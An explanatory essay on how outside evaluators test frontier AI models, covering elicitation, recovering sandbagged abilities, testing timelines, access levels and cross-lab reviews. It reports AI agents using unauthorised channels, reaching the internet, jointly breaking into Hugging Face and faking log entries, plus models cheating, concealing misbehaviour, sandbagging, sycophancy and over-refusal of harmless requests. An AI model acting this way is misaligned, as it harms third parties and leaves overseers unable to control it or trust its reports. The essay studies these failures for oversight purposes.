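METR (2025) was one of the outside reviewers of this work. It saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. OpenAI asked only for recommendations that its staff could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 and marked six as highly urgent.

Several of the reviewers' recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. This test mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three of OpenAI's four biology tests. METR recommended training on material more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added a set of procedures into which o3 had inserted errors. METR also asked for checks on the test itself. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models.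 At the reviewers' urging, OpenAI also reported how much of the model's failure came from refusals and how its scores changed with more attempts.

Even with the extra training data, the model fell short of the experts on ProtocolQA, so the review didn't overturn the result. Although METR trained nothing itself, its review made the result more credible, because OpenAI had now tried harder on the test where success would have mattered most.

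OpenAI turned down some of the reviewers' requests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), reviewers suggested taking the best of several attempts in every evaluation. OpenAI had done this in some evaluations and expected little gain from doing it in the rest. It also published no clear criteria for when a model counts as High. When METR raised this again, OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight as implemented and one as partly addressed. Reviewers can therefore help improve the elicitation but still be unable to check whether the score is below the threshold.

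### What a few examples can bring out

Training on worked solutions barely improved gpt-oss's hacking, but in the sandbagging game, training on one correct solution brought out all the ability that the sandbaggers were hiding. This is probably because gpt-oss had little hidden ability. It never refused on the hacking tests, and most of its failures were general ones, such as giving up too early or misusing its tools.

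Greenblatt and colleagues showed in 2024 how little data it takes to recover an ability a model already has. They trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring back the hidden ability without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training could also unlock abilities the demonstrations didn't cover, including some behind a different password.

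Fine-tuning on demonstrations became unreliable when the demonstrations were poor, which is a problem if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating. Even then, reinforcement learning often worked when testers could recognise a good answer. A developer has no special advantage in writing good demonstrations. A virologist or professional hacker outside the company may well write better ones, provided the company lets outsiders fine-tune the model.

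Supervised fine-tuning, or training on such demonstrations, has since become the most widely adopted way to recover hidden abilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) matched its results on eleven password-locked models by altering activations. They recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance by moving the activations along one direction until the values were close to those in honest answers. A direction they found with grade-school science questions also brought out hazardous knowledge that the model was withholding. But the direction differed depending on whether a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging, so a tester may need to know the cause. The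 developer may not know it, but would look for it in the training record.

These successes may overstate how well the methods work. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that when a planted ability is trivially easy to recover, success is little evidence for the method, because the model hid the ability poorly. The paper therefore describes new test models that resist both prompting and further training. Developers also have no proven way to recover hidden abilities from such models.

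### Contests and outside harnesses

Some of the best evidence that outsiders are good at getting models to show what they can do comes from two hacking competitions in March 2025. Petrov and Volkov, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, invited teams with AI agents to compete against people for a total of $7,500 in prizes.

The first competition had 20 challenges, and 403 teams registered. The organisers had set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half of the challenges, based on tests of their own agent. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The fastest, from a start-up that had spent about 500 hours on its harness, finished 20th overall. The entrant who spent 17 hours also solved 19, as did Palisade's own team, using off-the-shelf Claude Code and a suitable prompt. The fourth agent, from a team that Petrov and Volkov list under frontier AI companies, finished 30th. The challenges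 were too easy to separate the best agents except by speed, so the result is weak evidence about who is the better tester. It more strongly suggests that the organisers, who study AI hacking professionally, had underestimated what outsiders could get from the models.

In the second competition, a week later, the start-up's agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished 859th of more than 8,000 teams. Palisade's Claude Code solved only five, because about two-thirds of the challenges required interaction with external machines, which its harness wasn't designed for. A test with only that harness would have seriously understated what AI could do.

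Contests like these are cheap, but they only suit abilities that strangers can safely practise in public, which rules out helping to make a biological weapon. Petrov and Volkov also found it harder to attract entrants than they expected, as none of the nine AI security start-ups they invited accepted.

Outsiders have kept building harnesses since then. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the rise of "refinement loops", which repeatedly revise a solution in response to feedback. Some of these are add-ons to commercial AI systems, so their builders don't need the weights. ARC Prize also ran Astra in an outside harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver that it extended when guards and patrols appeared. It could hardly have done this in a harness that didn't let it run code.

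The head-to-head scores from 2026 still favour the developers. Opus 4.5 did better in Anthropic's harness, and Astra did better with OpenAI's context management, although in both cases the alternative was a standard harness meant for comparing many models. Project Zero's correction of Meta is a clearer example of an outsider beating a developer's published figure, but Project Zero belongs to a rival developer and has some of the world's best security researchers. The case shows that a company can be wrong about what its own test measures, but not that a typical evaluator would catch the mistake.

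Developers also get know-how from outsiders. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes running 50 hacking challenges with both an internal harness and one supplied by the outside company that wrote the challenges.

### Passing on the know-how

Harnesses are the easiest part to share. OpenAI gave METR its Codex guide, and ARC Prize publishes its testing code and now reports scores with both its own harness and the developer's features. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing a model in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change. For a dangerous-capability test, an evaluator could take the highest valid score as the best estimate, since poor elicitation makes scores too low. But an evaluator who uses only the developer's harness will repeat any mistakes in it.

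Developers could also hand over the prompts from their internal tests and the scores they got. METR moved in this direction when it included in its checklist for Anthropic the question of whether METR could get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally. An outsider whose score falls well short of the internal one knows that something is wrong with its test, while a higher score shows the developer that its own test missed some of what the model can do.

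Fine-tuning access is harder to arrange, but it doesn't require handing over the weights, and outside experts can write the demonstrations. They would still lack practice with large reinforcement-learning runs. When OpenAI's reviewers asked it to check that its fine-tuning of gpt-oss was getting the best performance, the company consulted its own researchers about the training settings and changed them where necessary. No reviewer could have supplied those settings, which may not work for the next model.

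A developer's sense that a score looks wrong is also hard to write down, because much of it comes from using the model every day. OpenAI's staff doubted Sol's 7.8% because they had seen what else the model could do. A developer could share part of this judgement by recording, before an outside test, what score it expects and why. If the result were far below the forecast, the evaluator would then have reason to look for a fault in the harness before publishing.

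## Time, staff and computing power before release

An evaluator who suspects a score is too low still has to find the fault, fix it and run the test again, and there often isn't time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's programming interface, before the model's release on 22 September. It tested the model on five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested conceptual reasoning on a collection of rated arguments.

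METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It called the evaluation preliminary and didn't try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model still cites external testing as consistent with the company's own finding that AI had not yet produced a sustained twofold acceleration. Six weeks later, after its eleven weeks inside the company, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both statements can be true, because METR's later estimate drew on newer models and didn't credit AI with all of the speed-up. But a ten-day test was weak support for a claim so close to the twofold mark.

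### Who gets how long

Developers and evaluators only occasionally disclose how long such tests last. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the public figures. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, gives the same dates for GPT-5.5 in its own report as the list does. The table shows a selection from the list, plus METR's figure for Opus 5.5.

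| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months (inferred from dates) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (METR said three weeks) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
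| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The only Google entry on the list is from 2024, when outside groups had black-box access to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks".

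The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and most evaluation methods. Among the models in the table released since the start of 2025, only GPT-5 came close. METR received a checkpoint on 10 July, four weeks before the launch, and had preliminary results by 1 August.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers said they now get days instead of weeks. The list doesn't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks within a year, then fell to two weeks. But the list includes only tests whose length someone chose to publish, and it mixes calendar days with working days.

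Opus 4.6 is the worst case on the list. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint twelve days before the launch and another two days later. It declined to give any formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Without an outside assessment, the regulator in the earlier model has only the developer's verdict to weigh.

### Long tasks make slow tests

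A test can't find a model's limit unless it includes tasks that the model fails. Most of METR's original tasks took its human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, the estimated range for its time horizon was 5 to 66 hours. METR needed longer tasks, which cost more at every stage.

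Somebody has to do a task to find out how long it takes. Suppose a task takes 40 hours and a skilled person costs $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in a study of the NanoGPT speedrun. One attempt costs $6,000, so 50 such tasks with three people on each would cost $900,000. (The size of the suite is invented.)

Running the model is expensive too. In the same study, METR allowed each of six models up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR then had to check whether the improvements were real. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 had sped up the training by about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. An evaluator in a hurry might have reported that all four had made progress.

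Rate limits slow testing further. According to Axios, testers often share a single connection to the model that has a usage cap. Suppose that one attempt at the simulated company network lasts 12 hours and the cap allows five attempts at once. Fifty attempts then take five days. If the transcripts show that the harness was discarding the model's notes, a second batch of fifty takes the testers to day ten. Ten business days are about two weeks, so even with the computers running through the weekends, the testers have no time for a third batch if they find another fault. A developer that can run all fifty attempts at once can finish the corrected batch in half a day.

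Grading is becoming the slowest part of testing. METR published its latest measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that were more open-ended and others that METR estimated would take people far longer than the old ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

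A computer can check whether a program works, but judging a research idea takes an expert's time. A tester with ten days will therefore be tempted to use only tasks that a computer can grade. Reinforcement learning has improved models most on those tasks, so a rushed test could overestimate a model's overall research ability, even while poor elicitation makes its scores on particular tasks too low.

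Some tests need materials that are hard to buy. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a hacking benchmark, one in which models have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. To do this responsibly, he said, he would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier company told him its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead.

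### Fewer than fifty people

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), while the leading developers employ thousands. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Its funding comes mainly from private philanthropy. AI companies give it free computing credits but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

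OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay, which comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, the daily figure was $23,000. METR's $71 million would pay for a year of agents for about 118 researchers at the median, or 12 at the 90th percentile, with nothing left for salaries. OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower than its prices, but these figures exclude the computing power for experiments.

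Small teams have to choose what to work on. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure some models late and skip others. In August it also had people working inside Anthropic while two employees and a contractor investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Developers could pay for more capacity, and Anthropic is paying for staff from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to work inside the company. Anthropic said the work was too urgent to wait, but that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources. In the earlier model's terms, the developer's money may reduce an outsider's typical error but also introduce a bias. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this worry with CNBC by asking what happens to an evaluator's business after an unfavourable report.

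The developers' advantage in staff and computing power helps the public only if they use it for testing, and there is little evidence on whether they do. OpenAI says the documented working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September 2026, a larger increase in absolute terms than in any other major research area. Much of that growth came after the Hugging Face attack in July. The figure covers research in general, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent testing a given model before its release.

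The release schedule suggests that developers don't have much time either. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) lists four Opus models that Anthropic released between 16 April and 22 September. Opus 4.8 followed its predecessor after 42 days, and Opus 5.5 followed Opus 5 after 60. Development can overlap, so Anthropic may have spent longer on each model. But neither the company's staff nor outside testers can spend months testing a finished model if the company replaces it every two months.

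### Who sets the release date

Time is the easiest of the developer's five advantages to share. Security and secrecy are decent reasons to withhold the weights and the training record, but they hardly apply to longer access through the same interface, which gives an evaluator more results without revealing either. The obstacle is the release date, which the developer sets. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and evaluators have to "stay on their good side". He thought that both the short tests and the limited access resulted from this.

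A company that delays a release loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors. Delay can also reduce safety if the new model behaves better than the one it will replace, as OpenAI reported of Astra, because the worse model stays in use longer. Allowing an early release would be reasonable in such a case, but the evidence that the new model was better would come from the developer's own tests.

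Developers can send outsiders earlier checkpoints to give them more time without delaying the release. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But the public then gets a different model from the one the evaluator tested. Repeating the most important tests briefly on the final version would catch some of the differences.

### Testing before the model is finished

A longer pre-release test may still come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 post quoted by Axios, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He argued that a smart misaligned model will already cause harm during training or the company's own tests. He had a recent example in that month's attack on Hugging Face. He concluded that outsiders should test models during training.

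How far this holds depends on the danger. If the fear is that a stranger will use a model to build a biological weapon, public release still matters most, because until then the stranger would have to steal the model or get help from an insider. If the fear is that the model itself will act against its developer's wishes, it has opportunities to do so as soon as the company gives it tools. AI that speeds up AI research can also pose a danger before release. METR's second question about Opus 5.5 was about a period that had already ended when the test began.

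METR reached a similar view from its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI had noticed incidents and told METR about them. METR found this reassuring, because monitoring that caught these problems would probably catch worse ones. But if a later model misbehaves much less, it may have improved or learned to evade the monitoring. METR called the answer "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", since an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. An evaluator who followed the model through training could at least see which behaviour the developer had penalised before the incidents stopped.

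Chan agreed that earlier testing would help, along with tighter sandboxes (closed-off environments for running a model) and better monitoring. He doubted that these measures would solve the problem, because it is hard for people to build a secure sandbox for something much smarter than they are. Tests during training can also cause the accidents they are meant to prevent, as the Hugging Face attack showed. An evaluator who examined three checkpoints of every model instead of one would also have to do three times as many tests with the same few people.

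Another way to avoid the rush before release is to assess companies instead of models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to periodically assess each developer's risk of losing control of its AI and combine the assessments into reports on the whole industry. METR has since tried this in the Frontier Risk Report. Evaluators can schedule such reviews months ahead and include models that the company uses internally and may never release.

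The weakness is the gap between reviews. A review every six months could have missed three of Anthropic's four Opus releases between April and September. METR planned to use extrapolation as well as tests, so reviewers could state how much more capable the next models could become before the review's conclusions stopped applying. Someone would then have to check each new model against that limit, which is a much smaller job than a full evaluation and one an outsider might manage in ten days.

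## What outsiders know that developers do not

More time and better access help outside evaluators learn more of what a developer knows. But an assessment also needs some knowledge that the company never had, and developers sometimes overlook what is in their own files. The earlier comparison of developer and outsider mostly assumed that the developer read its evidence correctly. If the developer also misreads its evidence by a typical amount *d*, in either direction, the expected loss from following its reading is *b*² + *d*². When *b* and *d* are both 0.2, the expected loss is 0.08, double the 0.04 it would be without the misreading.

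### Biologists, governments and rival models

Suppose a model gives a novice a ten-step plan for a laboratory procedure. A software engineer and a working virologist would score the plan very differently. The engineer can see that it is fluent and complete. The virologist may notice that step six never goes the way textbooks describe, so the novice would get stuck there, or that the model has supplied the one trick textbooks leave out.

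Developers therefore look for this expertise outside the company. OpenAI counts SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the independent evaluations that supplemented its own tests. When it assessed GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, it also gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model and let them try their own end-to-end biological scenarios. The specialists scored how much the model would help somebody like themselves compared with a novice, and identified particular steps where it gave real help. OpenAI reasoned that a fixed set of questions may miss what an expert would notice in realistic use.

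A developer can hire virologists, so their knowledge is probably the easiest outside knowledge to bring in-house. But the developer then also picks the experts and writes their survey. An organisation like SecureBio writes its own questions, so the developer has less chance to pick a lenient test.

Access to state secrets is harder to buy. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon needs people who know classified designs to judge its answers, and those people can't tell uncleared staff which answers were right. Intelligence agencies also know things about hostile states' hacking that no company does. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, gave as a reason for supporting the US government's AI testing institute, now called CAISI, that much of the expertise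 on threats to national security is "going to reside within government".

The US and UK institutes published their first joint pre-release test in late 2024, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model scored below human experts on biological research questions but beat them in some cases when it had bioinformatics tools. When the testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, it also gave answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, and NIST, the US standards agency, reported that their engineers, scientists and subject specialists gave OpenAI the findings before release.

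None of the findings about Claude obviously required secret knowledge, and the institutes could hardly publish a finding that did. Sellitto's remark is better evidence than the results, because a developer was admitting that it lacked something. But the public cannot tell how much government secrets have improved a test.

Third, outsiders can compare models from different companies, which requires no secrets. Suppose a developer finds that its new model stalls at machine four of the simulated company network. An outsider who knows that a rival's older and generally weaker model reaches machine twelve on the same network has good reason to suspect that the developer's harness is at fault. The UK institute is well placed to notice this because it runs its own cyber ranges and has had early access to models from more than one company. A developer can buy access to a rival's released model, but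 it normally can't get an unreleased model or a version without refusals.

In the 2024 test, the institutes also ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and the previous Sonnet as reference models to help interpret the new Sonnet's scores. The new Sonnet solved 90% of a set of non-expert cyber tasks, more than GPT-4o or the previous Sonnet. It solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks, a score that means little without a comparison. A shared test can still be unfair to one company's model, as the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 was to OpenAI's. METR has since extended the comparison from models to companies by assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise for its Frontier Risk Report.

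### Sixteen members of staff

A company with full access to its model can still reason badly about the evidence, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 risk report. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, METR explained why it found this support inadequate.

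The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people would have ticked that box whether they put the chance at 2% or 40%, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. A 40% chance would be alarming in a report that rates the risk as very low.

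Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up with anyone who had given the reassuring answer. METR thought people might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no, and Anthropic was expected to correct the sentence.

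The survey's wording also favored one answer. Anthropic told respondents the survey was a main input on "ruling out or in" its next safety level, and it headed the key table with a request for capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The sample was small too. If one in ten of a company's researchers think a model has crossed a line, a random sample of 16 will miss all of them about 19% of the time.

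METR also knew something about such surveys that Anthropic had apparently not taken into account. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

METR's most serious objection was to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, and treated this as enough to call the risk low. METR pointed out that AI might greatly accelerate progress just by running all the experiments and analysing the results, while people still chose the direction. METR later estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, with people still in charge of the research, which showed that this possibility was real.

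METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Anthropic's unpublished evidence helped, but METR relied substantially on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic arguably got the answer right, but a survey that gives the same result at 2% and at 40% can't be trusted to get it right next time. Evidence from public use also comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model.

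METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, was more favourable. It assessed the risk that Opus 4.6 would itself take harmful actions against people's wishes. METR read Anthropic's report without redactions, found that it generally presented the evidence clearly, and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It doubted whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised them as tests. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. Here too, METR said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use.

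METR accepted the presentation of the sabotage evidence in one review and rejected an argument that rested on a poor survey in the other, which suggests that it was not simply hard to please. Everything it objected to in the survey was visible in the questions and answers, so someone at Anthropic could have raised the same objections before publication.

### Rivals with a customer's view

The reviewers had METR's skills and part of Anthropic's information. Testers who are as skilled as the developer but have little access can help show how much skill achieves without that information. OpenAI and Anthropic were in this position in the summer of 2025, when each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models.

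Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through the programming interfaces that any customer can use, with some of the outer safety filters relaxed. Neither company got the other's weights, checkpoints or training records. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a version of Claude as an automated auditor. The auditor played the user in thousands of long simulated conversations with OpenAI's models, and another copy of Claude scored the conversations.

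Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse when the instructions encouraged it. They helped simulated users look for drugs and stolen identities and plan terrorist attacks, and in most cases a direct request was enough. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models, although it refused harmless requests more often. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, agreeing with users too readily, sometimes even when they seemed delusional.

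OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than o3. In one of the jailbreak tests, though, Claude's apparent weakness disappeared once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, and their accuracy was low when they answered. They were the best of the group at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

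Skilled testers with a customer's access can therefore find serious faults quickly, at least in how a model behaves. This agrees with the *AuditBench* experiments, in which tools that needed no access to the model's internals were the best at exposing bad behavior. The exercise didn't test for dangerous capabilities in the same way, so it can't show that skill makes up for a lack of fine-tuning access when testing for them. Bowman and colleagues couldn't use any evaluation that required the models' private reasoning. They also avoided precise comparisons, partly because they had more access to their own models and knew them better.

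It is less clear how much the developers learned. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results broadly matched its existing research priorities, and that it had found similar strengths in its reasoning models internally. But it said a few unusual scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, were useful additions to its own tests.

A competitor gains from finding faults in a model, which is the opposite of the developer's bias, so the two biases might partly cancel out. But two companies that test each other at the same time may both prefer to go easy. Anthropic praised o3, which counts against the worry that rivals are too eager to find fault, and its blunt account of GPT-4.1 counts against the worry that they go easy. Still, one exercise on models already on sale can't settle what rivals would do if their findings could delay a launch.

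### The breach that the victim noticed first

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had the models, the logs and the agents' written reasoning and Hugging Face had none of these. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June alert.

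| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised channel to communicate, and others reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and then resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The agents carry out the main intrusion into Hugging Face |
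| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and said the company had detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. OpenAI took four more days to establish that the agents were its own. OpenAI's investigation started with an internal alert, so it might have discovered the breach without Hugging Face's announcement, but not until a week after the damage.

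OpenAI concluded that its oversight had failed in several ways. It used automatic monitors to read models' reasoning during many training runs and in most of its staff's coding agents, but had not switched them on for these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be too optimistic, because it had improved the monitors with hindsight from the investigation. The people who handled the July incident were not the people who had seen the warning signs in May, and the leaders responsible didn't understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

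Somebody had the information, but it didn't reach the people who could act on it. This is a different failure from a biased report, because nobody at OpenAI had an obvious interest in letting its agents attack another company. The bigger a developer's information advantage, the more material it has to read. An economic model that treats the company as a single expert leaves out the problem of getting information to the right people within it.

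OpenAI let outsiders investigate afterwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to answer questions and provide more data. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They estimated that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had communicated, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

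Three people couldn't read all of that in six days, so the investigators handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst, because copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have caught it. They also noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make their account too charitable.

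Agents had faked small entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators couldn't completely rule out more serious tampering. A developer's logs give it an information advantage only while they are accurate, so more capable agents could reduce that advantage by falsifying them.

Greenblatt later wrote, in a post that Mother Jones quotes, that he lacked "good approaches for understanding/overseeing" AI when many agents work together. Neither the investigators' expertise nor OpenAI's access had solved that problem. The investigators also never examined why OpenAI had missed the warnings, because OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were outside their scope. The public has only OpenAI's account of why it missed them.

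### What OpenAI found in its own records

Supporters of self-assessment can fairly reply that developers find things outsiders miss, and sometimes publish them even when they are embarrassing. After the same breach, for example, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible, and found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment as training went on. Training had rewarded this in some cases, so OpenAI had probably been strengthening the behaviour that later caused the breach. It published the finding in August.

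One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate, which might explain why they cooperated so readily. The investigators couldn't look into this because the earlier incidents in training were out of scope. OpenAI, which had the training record, found that unauthorised communication between agents had risen during the same run.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this, but the breach was already public, and Axios reported that the Alabama attorney general's office had sent the company a subpoena that week. A company that publishes bad news about a public disaster may still keep quiet about a problem that no outsider has noticed. The timing also limits what the example shows about the value of inside information, because OpenAI could have searched the same training record before the July tests but did so only after its agents had broken into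 another company.

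## How far developers have opened up to outside evaluators

The case for self-assessment depends on the claim that developers can't give outsiders the same advantages without unacceptable harm to security, trade secrets or release schedules. That claim was hard to test while developers shared very little. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders into their offices to read internal code and training records, so we can now compare some of the predicted harms with what happened.

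### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues published a scale that makes it easier to judge how far the companies went. They separate three things a developer can share: the model, information about it, and time to work on it. They combine these into three access levels.

At Level 1, the evaluator gets black-box access, which on this scale includes checkpoints, a helpful-only model, the raw chain of thought and a switch for the developer's filters. The developer shares the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message), details of its safeguards, and an outline of the dangerous topics in the training data. It only has to make brief statements about its own tests, such as whether any results conflicted. The evaluator has at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues think this level suits a minor update or a low-risk model,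 and they expect it to reveal only obvious problems. Little of this access is new. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as its launch candidates.

Level 2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities, control over how the model samples its words, and the filters' responses to each prompt. The developer also describes its internal tests in detail. The minimum is again 20 business days. This level suits a model significantly more capable than the last one.

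Level 3 gives evaluators the model's activations and its gradients, which a training program uses to work out how to change each weight. Evaluators can also write their own training objective and inspect the filters directly. The developer supplies a breakdown of the training data, its full internal test reports with transcripts, and the design of its harness. This takes more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for large jumps in ability when the release decision depends on the result, or when privacy tools can make such access safe.

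On the simulated company network, an evaluator at Level 1 could rule out refusals. At Level 2, the evaluator could also train the model on a worked solution, and at Level 3, they could also search its activations for sandbagging.

More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator who has output probabilities needs fewer runs to get a precise result, which helps when time is short. But Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can hardly find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) by sending prompts, even if they have read the whole dataset. And an evaluator with one week doesn't have time to work through a large set of internal documents.

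The levels are meant to spell out the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give external evaluators. Under the code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, which Charnock and colleagues match to Levels 1, 2 and 3.

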